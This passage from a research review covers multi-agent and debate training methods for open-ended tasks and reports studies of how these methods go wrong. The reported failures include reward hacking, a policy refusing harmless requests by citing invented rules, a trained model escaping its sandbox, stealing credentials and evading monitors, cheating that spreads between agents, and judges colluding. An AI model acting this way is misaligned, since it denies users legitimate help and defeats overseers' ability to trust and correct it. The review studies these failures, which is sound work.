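Elasky and colleagues compare debate with the middle column and find an improvement in five of the eight rows. Debate improves on the "solution only" column, which is closer to ordinary RLAIF, in four rows. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did no better with a debate than with the solution alone, and the smallest Qwen judge did worse with a debate.

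In the original five pairings, which covered logic and programming, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Every model tested was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose critiques didn't help, so this advantage alone wasn't enough.

The second condition depends on how the judge behaves. When the stronger judges reached a correct verdict, they had worked through the problem themselves in 78% to 100% of the cases reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one, when it mostly summarised the arguments instead. The study can't show how much each condition contributes, because it had only five pairings and the two conditions held or failed together.

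Even the stronger judges may depend heavily on the critic. In the update, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop would happen anyway, since the questions the critic gets wrong tend to be hard. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often approves the critic's verdict without checking it independently, although it was instructed to do so. A critic could exploit this during training.

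When debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings of the first study, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that it rejected barely changed. This is useful for training because a model learns to repeat the wrong solutions that the judge accepts.

However, these critics had no reason to attack a correct solution. Julian Michael, a co-author of the 2024 study of trained debaters, commented that the set-up sounded like a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial and plan to train models in both kinds of game. Their result shows when a critic's information is useful, but they haven't yet tested whether a critic stays informative once it is rewarded for winning.

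They also found that replies after the first critique made almost no difference. Kenton and colleagues found the same with their normal judge but not with their weakened one. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, the effect of a reply depended on the task. A developer might therefore start with one critique and add a reply only if the judge can't assess the critique without one.

### Tasks without an answer key

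All the successful training results come from mathematics problems with known final answers. Of the trained debates described so far, the only ones on another subject used reading tests, which also have answer keys. Kenton and colleagues call tasks without an answer key the most important open question.

Results on mathematics may make debate look more effective than it would be on other tasks. The Gemini judge could solve two thirds of the problems without help, so it often had its own answer to compare with Alice's. A judge of essays or research plans has no such answer, and Kenton and colleagues expect it to have more trouble telling persuasive nonsense from sound argument. In one respect, though, their version of mathematics was harder than it needed to be. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number,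 so even after finding the fault the judge might have to solve the whole problem again. If the task were to check a proof, finding a genuine gap would be enough to show that the proof fails.

They also found that Alice earned much higher rewards on the problems she had trained on than on new ones when rewards came from an answer key, but that the difference was smaller when they came from a judge. The likely reason is that a mathematical technique helps with some problems, whereas a way of fooling the judge works on nearly all of them. If so, in subjective tasks, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's answers to many others.

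The nearest case to debate training on an open-ended task is *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-14B to propose research ideas. Two copies of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, discussed whether each proposal matched the main idea of a published paper on the same question, and a third copy gave a reward of 1 or 0. Only the model proposing ideas was trained, and it took no part in the discussion. The published paper's abstract also served as a kind of answer key, so a better idea that differed from the paper's would get no reward.

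Salimi and colleagues' work still shows how a judge can fail on such a task. With a single judge, the model learned to write a placeholder, such as "the answer part", instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea while reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and gave full reward. On 177 examples labelled by experts, 85% of the ideas that the single judge rewarded deserved the reward, compared with all of those that the three-part discussion rewarded. But they had used the same examples to choose among their judge designs, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the final design would do on new ideas.

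For tasks with no reference answer, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small model and a small judge, then measuring the results with a much stronger judge that takes no part in training. This would show whether the small judge had been fooled in ways the stronger one can detect, but it would miss any mistake that both judges make.

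## Games with hidden roles, checkable criticisms and self-set questions

In debate, a judge decides the whole outcome. Other methods build a game around an open-ended task so that a known fact or an outside check determines part of the score. In SpyRL, players try to spot the writer who worked from incomplete information. In reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (RLAC), a critic must name a fault specific enough to check. Language Self-Play has a model set its own tasks, but still uses a reward model to score the answers.

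### Spotting the writer who saw less

*From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bases SpyRL on the party game Who Is the Spy? The model in training runs all five players, who do the same task. Four players, the civilians, get the full input, while the spy gets a copy with about 20% of the text missing. The players then read all five outputs and vote on who the spy is.

Suppose the task is to write a story about a lighthouse keeper who gets a letter for the previous keeper, who never existed. The spy's copy leaves out "who never existed", so the spy writes about a keeper who drowned. Three of the four civilians write about a man nobody can trace. The fourth writes a subtle story in which the letter hardly matters. Three players vote for the spy and two vote for the fourth civilian.

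Each player who voted for the spy earns 1 as a detector, and the others earn 0. A program can check this exactly, because it chose the spy. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive:

$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_s - \bar m), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}\,(m_s - \bar m) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar m)$$

Here $m_s$ is the number of votes for the spy, $m_j$ is the number for civilian $j$, and $\bar m$ is the average number of votes per civilian. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the two kinds of competition count. If both weights are 1, the spy in the example gets −2.5, the fourth civilian gets about −0.88 and the other three get about 1.13 each. The rewards add up to zero.

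Playing the spy is harder, so the method subtracts a running average for each role before updating the model. It also alternates between training detectors and training writers. Detectors train until they find the spy at least 90% of the time, and writers then train until the detectors' error rate reaches 40%. Training both at once cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 from 68.2% to 53.1%.

Training with SpyRL improved both summaries and stories. On long government reports, Qwen3-4B's ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, rose from 30.2 to 36.7. GPT-4o picked the trained model's summaries over the untrained model's 74.6% of the time. Ten PhD students ranked stories without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred SpyRL's to the untrained model's on 80% of one set of prompts and 85% of another.

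Wang and colleagues also trained models the usual way, with a judge scoring stories against a rubric. On one benchmark, SpyRL's stories won 59.3% of comparisons against the model trained with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, and 48.9% against the model trained with GPT-4o as the judge. Training with the game therefore worked about as well as training with a strong judge, and saved roughly $900 in judging costs.

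In a mathematical version of the game, players write and solve a problem based on a partly hidden text. Training on this version raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4% to 50.4%, but the model wrote worse stories than it did before the training.

### What the votes measure

Only the detectors have a verifiable reward. The writers' reward still depends on other models' opinions, and the paper's pseudocode labels it non-verifiable. The detectors are trained to identify who saw the full input, a question with a known answer. This training should make the opinions behind the writers' reward better informed, but identifying who saw the full input is different from judging who wrote best.

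The civilians all saw the same prompt, so any vote for a civilian is a mistake. If detectors never made mistakes, all civilians would get the same reward, and subtracting the role's average reward would soon leave them nothing to learn from. The pressure to write better than another civilian therefore comes only from mistaken votes, and it improves the writing only if those votes go mostly to weak work. In the lighthouse example, they went to what may have been the best story.

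Wang and colleagues checked whether votes track output quality by having GPT-4o rank the outputs from 100 games on each of two tasks. Players with more votes tended to have worse outputs. But the comparison included the spies, who had a handicap and probably got most of the votes, so it doesn't show that votes track quality among civilians.

The printed instructions for the story game also differ from the main description. In the instructions, the spy sees no prompt, and detectors see the real prompt and a list of faults to look for, such as shallow plots and clichés. Detectors can then find the spy mostly by noticing who is off topic, and the list makes each detector partly a judge with a rubric. It's unclear how much of the improvement in writing comes from the game and how much from the list.

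A civilian could win without writing well if it proved that it saw the input, for example by repeating distinctive words from the prompt or packing a summary with details from every part of a report. Players that train together could also settle on a phrase that only informed players can produce. The spy wins by hiding what it doesn't know, so the game rewards a fifth of the writing for guessing convincingly about missing material.

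### Lessons from games with a rule-based winner

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained models on complete hidden-role games, where the rules decide who wins. One of the three training games, Undercover, closely resembles the one in SpyRL, except that the hidden players get a slightly different secret word. Qwen3-4B first imitated winning turns by stronger models and then trained on wins and losses. The second stage raised its win rate against the larger Gemma-3-27B from 56.7% to 81.1%, and from 39.7% to 54.4% on three games it had not trained on. In a repeat run, the gain on new games had vanished after 180 updates.

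Players who had to find the hidden side learned to share information and coordinate their votes, which also helped against an unfamiliar opponent. Hidden players learned to state fewer known falsehoods, but the share of their speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%, and to 40% with longer training. A false statement of fact is easier to expose from the game record than a false suspicion.

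The habit carried over to a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. Outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations hardly changed. The spy in SpyRL has a similar incentive to say things that nobody can refute, though He and colleagues didn't study SpyRL.

They also found that training collapsed after about 90 updates when one policy played both sides, but stayed stable when the policy played a single seat with frozen teammates against a frozen opponent.

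### One named fault and an outside check

A fact-checker can go through everything in a biography, but a text of eight sentences contains about 30 separate claims. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, have a critic choose which claims to check. Their objective is

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y, c)\right]$$

where $R$ is 1 if output $y$ passes check $c$ for prompt $x$, and 0 if it fails. A text is fully correct only if its weakest claim is true. If 3 of 30 claims are false, a check chosen at random misses all three errors 90% of the time, but a critic that can recognise one of them needs only a single check.

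For biographies, the critic gives the number of a sentence and states the claim it disputes in at most eight words. The validator first checks that the sentence makes that claim, so the critic can't invent one, and then compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. If it is true, the generator gets 1 and the critic gets 0. The generator then trains to prefer biographies that passed over those that failed, and the critic trains to prefer criticisms that the validator confirmed.

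The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, averaged over 50 people who did not appear in training.

| Training | True claims | False claims | Share true | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | none |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | none |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

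RLAC did at least as well as full checking with about a sixth as many checks. However, the same fact-checking system supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so a false claim that it accepts would count as a success in both.

For programs, the critic proposes an input that it expects to cause a failure. The validator runs the input through the generated program and a reference solution, and the critic wins if the outputs differ. RLAC raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on a set of programming benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a full set of tests. It ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, or 97.5% fewer. Most of this reduction came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, though RLAC also ran fewer tests per problem (about 96 instead of 357).

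### Avoiding faults without doing better

RLAC's score measures whether a critic can find a fault that the validator can confirm. For code this is close to the real goal, since a program with no failing input is correct, but a model can avoid faults in a biography by saying less. This happened when Wu and colleagues froze the critic while training Qwen3-4B. The share of true claims was slightly higher than with a trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but the biographies contained 17.8 true claims instead of 21.6. Training the critic reduced the problem in this case, but the reward doesn't measure how much information a biography contains, so one made up of vague praise would still give any critic little to check.

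In the programming experiment, a frozen critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator learned to avoid the tests the critic usually proposed. A trained critic stayed above 39%.

The critic also has a loophole, because the validator accepts any input for which the reference solution gives a definite output, even if the problem doesn't require programs to handle it. If a problem covers only positive numbers and the critic submits −1, a correct program may fail the test because it handles −1 differently from the reference.

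RLAC depends on its validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of true claims fell to 60.7%, below the untrained model's 61.9%. They expect RLAC to work for stories and scientific writing too. In a story, a validator could confirm a critic's claim that a character's eyes change colour, but only another judge could decide whether the ending feels unearned.

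### Setting hard instructions without writing nonsense

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plays two roles. As the *challenger* it writes an instruction, and as the *solver* it writes several answers, which a frozen reward model scores. The solver trains on these scores much as in GRPO, and the challenger's reward is the negative of the average score for its instruction. If three instructions get average scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the challenger becomes more likely to write instructions like the third.

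The trouble is that a meaningless instruction also leads to low scores. Two things hold the challenger back. One is the usual KL penalty, which here also keeps the instructions in ordinary language. The other is a quality score from 0 to 7, which the original model gives to each instruction and answer together. It awards a point each for things like a clear task, a well-structured instruction and a helpful answer. The method adds this score to both players' rewards, so the challenger earns

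$$r_{\text{challenger}} = -V + V_Q$$

where $V$ is the average score from the reward model and $V_Q$ is the average quality score. Suppose a nonsense instruction has $V = -2$ and $V_Q = 1$, while a hard but sensible one has $V = 1$ and $V_Q = 6$. Without the quality score, the challenger would earn 2 for the nonsense and −1 for the sensible instruction. With it, the rewards are 3 and 5.

Most of the quality points in this formula concern the answer, so the challenger scores best when the original model rates an answer highly and the reward model rates it poorly. This gives the challenger a new incentive to find instructions on which its two graders disagree, whether or not those instructions are useful to practise.

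It can also write clearly worded instructions that are impossible to carry out. After 1,000 rounds, one of its instructions was to build a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on a 12-litre scuba tank. The solver's response described the task as highly challenging but still offered a design. It also gave the pressure at that depth as about 1,000 times the surface pressure, when the correct figure is about 11 times. No part of the training looked up such facts.

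When Kuba and colleagues used an earlier reward model, the solver also learned a shortcut, answering most instructions in Python even when code didn't help. They report that adding the quality score let training continue more or less indefinitely. They also switched to a reward model whose scores better matched the final evaluation.

The gains were modest. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions with GPT-4o as judge, the trained model beat the original 40.6% of the time. Ties count separately, so the original would win a third of comparisons with itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing instructions reached 40.9%, and Language Self-Play then raised that model to 43.1%. Most of the improvement was on conversational questions, and performance on some other types got worse.

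### Grounding the questions in documents

*SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) bases each task on a Wikipedia page that the solver doesn't see. A frozen copy of the original model reads the page and writes a checklist for the answer, and the solver has to search for the information. The challenger, which sets the tasks, gets the highest reward when the solver meets about half of the checklist, so an impossible task is rewarded no more than a trivial one. Qwen3-8B's average on eight open-ended benchmarks rose from 37.7 to 43.1, with a stronger model as grader.

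The frozen model also rejects tasks that are unrelated to the page or refer to things the solver couldn't identify. Without this filter, the challenger drifted towards generic tasks and the average fell to 37.4. Without a penalty for long answers, the solver's answers kept getting longer because the judge favoured length, and the average fell to 32.8. In *J-Zero* (2026), the challenger still aims for low solver scores but is also rewarded for variety and validity.

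*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) points out that a challenger aiming for a fixed success rate may find questions that produce that rate whatever the solver does, and learning then stops. For example, a solver asked to guess the result of a coin toss will be right half the time, however capable it becomes. SCOPE's filter would probably catch that example, but a capable challenger could hide the same kind of chance in a question about a real document.

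### How much outside checking remains

| Method | What is settled from outside | What models still decide |
|---|---|---|
| RLAC, programs | Whether the output matches a reference solution's | Which input to try |
| RLAC, biographies | Whether Wikipedia supports a claim | Which claim to check |
| SpyRL | Who had the incomplete input | Which writing looks suspicious |
| SCOPE | Nothing, but a real document informs the checklist | The checklist and the marks |
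| Language Self-Play | Nothing | The quality of instructions and answers |

Of the three methods, RLAC keeps the most outside checking, and it saves effort by choosing where to use it. SpyRL needs no knowledge of the subject, so it is easier to apply to new tasks, but winning is less closely tied to quality. Language Self-Play needs no supply of instructions, but Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model still limits its results.

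If a model writes an essay arguing for a carbon tax from a long report, RLAC could catch a wrong emissions figure, and SpyRL could favour a writer that had read the whole report. Language Self-Play could generate further essay questions. A judge would still have to decide whether the argument is any good.

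## How these setups can produce misaligned models

Almost every method described so far bases part of the score on a model's judgment. A policy that learns to exploit that judgment produces worse work, and may also behave differently on other tasks as a result. Agents that train together can copy one another's bad habits or settle on an easy way to earn rewards. Most of the evidence comes from single models trained against a fixed grader, or from models working together after training. Fewer results come from groups trained together, so applying the other findings to such groups requires some inference.

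### Learning to mislead a judge

Liu and colleagues trained policies on ordinary non-verifiable requests, with a judge as the only source of reward. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. It scored existing answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Each small judge then supplied the rewards for training a policy on about 117,000 other requests. The policies started as Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen3-4B. During training, gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 new requests, to check whether higher rewards meant better answers.

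Some of the small judges gave a score straight away, and every policy trained with them hacked its reward. These judges ended up giving most of the policies full marks, while the large judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges of this kind delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

Other small judges, trained on the large judge's written reasoning, reasoned before scoring. Policies trained with these judges earned rising scores from the large judge, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But the Llama policy had learned to refuse harmless requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and add text praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 100 answers they inspected.

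The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On its harder general prompts, the policy scored 39.1%. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the general ones. Its answers listed extra requirements the user had never set, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark the other answer down for missing them.

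A developer could not have predicted any of this from how well the small judges agreed with the large one. The table shows this agreement on a fixed test set, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Small judge | Agreement | Large judge's final scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores at once | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores at once with a checklist | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, trained by rewards alone | 86.0 | Low |
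| 4B, reasons, trained on the large judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, trained on the large judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from detailed supervision of its reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a small judge that copies a large judge's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a policy that finds a weakness can exploit it in both judges. This wouldn't explain why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, unless judge models from different companies share the weakness.

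The result weakens a safeguard that Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggested for debate: training with a small judge and measuring the outcome with a much stronger one. Here the stronger judge was 30 times the size of the smallest judge that produced the trick, and it still gave high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target this pattern. Reading a sample of the answers was enough to find the problem.

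Only the Llama policy, not the two Qwen policies, did this well on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depends on the starting model. The experiment also had only one policy and a frozen judge, with no critic. Kenton and colleagues saw a solver trained alone forge approval in a similar way, and this behavior disappeared when a critic read the solver's work. A critic should be able to point out an invented rule easily, but critics can also learn to mislead judges.

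### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

Learning to cheat on some tasks could change a model's behavior in general. This is a greater worry than cheating limited to the tasks that reward it, because a developer could fix those tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in the company's training environments also became misaligned on other prompts.

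Follow-up studies support this to different degrees. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found some emergent misalignment outside a company's production training. But a reader commented that misalignment was rare on every test except one, and that the error bars were fairly wide.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when a model began to hack its rewards, but not in runs that never learned to hack. The paper also tested *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training present hacking as acceptable so that the model has less reason to connect it with being a bad assistant. Models trained this way hacked but scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked. Teaching a model through invented documents that hacking is acceptable did not protect it, even though the model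 defended the belief when challenged. Inoculation prompts don't always work. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, the version whose prompt asked the model to hack had the highest average rate of misalignment.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report the most severe case so far in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable, to roughly approximate a company that had not tried to prevent hacking. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

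The same model appeared aligned in tests with no clear grader, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation or of sabotaging research. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but researchers could get it to comply by saying that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* contrasts this model's behavior with earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, in which training a model to write insecure code made it immoral in general.

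This pattern is less alarming than general malice, but harder to detect. Qi and colleagues say that ordinary alignment tests give little sign that anything is wrong. The pattern also suggests that the amount of hacking matters. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes a study of another training run in which successful hacking stayed very rare and the researchers found no sign of a misaligned persona.

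All these results come from training one model at a time. Training a group could have the same effect if its members' rewards are easy to hack, and methods in which models grade one another offer many opportunities for hacking. It is less clear whether a model that deceives its peers generalises in the same way as one that deceives a test program.

He and colleagues' hidden-role games provide some evidence from a game with several players. Being evasive helped the model win, and it stayed evasive in a later test of honesty.

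### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers changed what models believed about the grader to distinguish models that try to please their grader from models that try to help their user.

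One method for detecting reward-seeking uses two copies of a model. The first copy trains on thousands of invented articles and memos describing a world where the grader rewards one kind of behaviour and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. The second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks. If the model follows its developer, each copy will do what the leadership prefers in its documents, whereas if the model seeks reward, each copy will do what the grader rewards.

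The documents need to describe the grader's and the user's preferences as conflicting. When Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, models tended to assume that the others shared it, so a model that wrote code the way the grader liked may just have been trying to please the user.

They tried the method on four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

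| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

To compare behaviours that start from different rates, Højmark and colleagues use a gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the rate when the grader favours the behaviour and $R_2$ is the rate when it favours the opposite. For the promise test, the result is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before it read any documents. Its honesty therefore depended largely on believing that a grader would reward honesty, although one party wanted it to be honest in both worlds.

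The grader's influence also grew on trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Behavior in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed much less during training. This makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints had just become more obedient to everyone.

Training a model to hack rewards had a similar effect. For one style choice, the grader's preference shifted the behaviour of an ordinary gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points on average, and the behaviour of a copy trained to hack by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

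The method is imperfect. When Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had deliberately trained to please users, the model slightly favoured the grader on three of four tests. They suspect the training hadn't fully worked. The increase across the o3 checkpoints was also less clear on two of their four main coding tests.

Bronson Schoen, a co-author, commented that the models in the paper were "almost certainly not trained with any multi-agent training". Group training might make the problem worse, because several of the methods directly reward an agent for anticipating what other models will approve. For instance, in CoNL an agent earns part of its reward by ranking answers as the majority does. An agent that gets better at this learns a general skill that a reward-seeker needs, but we can't infer from the o3 results how much more the agent would then rely on that skill.

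### How training spreads traits that nobody rewarded

A trait can become more common without affecting the reward at all, as long as it tends to appear in answers that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level is

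$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

For a language model, $z$ can be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $w$ is how strongly training favours that answer. The covariance is positive when training, on average, favours answers with the trait more than answers without it.

Suppose half of a model's answers to requests for advice sound more certain than the evidence allows. A judge gives these overconfident answers an average reward of 0.7 and the others 0.5, perhaps because the overconfident ones happen to be better organised. The covariance between overconfidence and reward is 0.05, and the average reward is 0.6. If training favours answers in proportion to their rewards, one round raises the overconfident share by 0.05/0.6, from 50% to about 58%. This can happen even if the judge isn't scoring confidence. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates of this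 kind closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Van der Weij and colleagues hope developers will be able to remove the pressures that favour misaligned traits instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

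One such pressure may come from variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours a model that thinks about reward over one that has learned habits that score well. Working out what the grader rewards can raise the score on every kind of task, while a trick that works on one kind helps only when that kind comes up. In the toy model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very rare at the start, as long as the training is diverse enough. This is a hypothesis about real models, and it conflicts with the usual advice to make training more varied so that a model can't rely on shortcuts.

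In a group, the covariance also depends on the peers. If they prefer overconfident answers, the generator becomes more overconfident. If the peers are copies of the generator, their preferences may change as the generator changes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code around the tests. Agents could act honestly by submitting a correct program or by stopping to report the fault, or they could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test.

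When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled by a program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. A single example produced most of the effect, as the next table shows for three OpenAI models.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
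|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The high figure for gpt-5.6-luna in the first column may be due to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they worked alone and had read this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and had not read it.

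Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the record may simply show agents a method that works. Both probably contribute. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record labelled it as rejected, which supports the first explanation. But many still copied it. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat cheated anyway.

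The cheating partly carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over through the notes.

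Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

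Some agents resisted cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. This may not hold in other settings. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating, if they came early. With one cheater in the record and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

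These agents' weights stayed fixed, so they learned nothing permanently. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would cause lasting misalignment if it entered a shared memory or a training set. GRPO's arithmetic suggests that training on such cheats could. Suppose only cheats pass the test and 7% of rollouts cheat. Each cheat then gets an advantage of about 3.6, so training strongly reinforces it. If the agents can read one another's work and copying raises the share that cheat to 94%, each honest rollout gets an advantage of about −4.0, so training would push the model away from honesty and make the cheating permanent.

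Training methods differ in how easily they let a trick spread between models. In CoNL, agents read one another's full answers, so they can see a trick that another agent uses. In Co-RL, the models exchange only final answers, which can pass on a mistake but don't show the method behind it.

### Why mutual graders may approve everything

Agents can collude without making a plan, because approving everything is an easy way to agree. Suppose two judges each earn a reward when their verdicts match, and each assesses an answer correctly 70% of the time. If both judge honestly and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 58% of answers, whereas they would agree on all of them if both approved everything.

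An honest judge approves 54% of the answers, counting its mistakes. A judge that approves everything therefore agrees with an honest partner 54% of the time, slightly less often than an honest judge would. But once its partner approves more than 8% of answers without checking them, approving everything earns more reward than judging honestly. If both judges approve everything without checking, both get the full reward. If 75% of the answers were good, approving everything would earn more reward even with an honest partner.

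Shared weights remove most of this barrier. Two copies of one model are likely to react to the same cue, such as a confident tone, and skip the check on the same answers, whereas two separate models that sometimes skip it will usually do so on different answers. The table shows how often the judges agree in each case, assuming the cue is unrelated to quality.

| Share approved without checking | Each judge skips at random | Both skip the same answers |
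|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 62.2% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training tends to reverse a small step towards easy approval when the models are separate, because the step lowers the reward, whereas every step raises the reward when the models are copies that react alike.

Multi-agent training has produced this outcome at least once, when Xue and colleagues rewarded CoMAS's critics for agreeing with one another. Agents can also learn to reject solutions too easily, as the CoMAS agents did when they scored solutions without critiques.

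The way a method assigns rewards also affects whether agents learn to mark each other generously. If an agent's reward is the mark a peer gives it, the peer gains nothing by being generous. But if the method trains every part of the conversation on the sum of the agents' rewards, a generous mark raises the reward for the peer that gave it too. CoNL avoids this by applying each reward only to the text that earned it. Making agents compete for a fixed total, as in debate, also removes the benefit of approving each other's work.

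*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, tested a simpler case by training models in four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involved evaluating their own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A model that grades itself can be lenient without a partner, so this result supports the concern about shared weights only indirectly.

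Capable agents may also coordinate on purpose. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* reports that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations worked together in June 2026 to reverse-engineer their answer keys and hide what they were doing. Nobody had given them a tool for communicating, so separating agents may not be enough to prevent collusion. Because these agents were taking tests, the episode can't show whether training them together would teach them to collude.

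### Competing for an audience

Competition stops agents from approving one another's work, but it can reward deception. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to win over audiences in three simulated settings. The table shows how success and misconduct changed.

| Setting | Gain in success | Change in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
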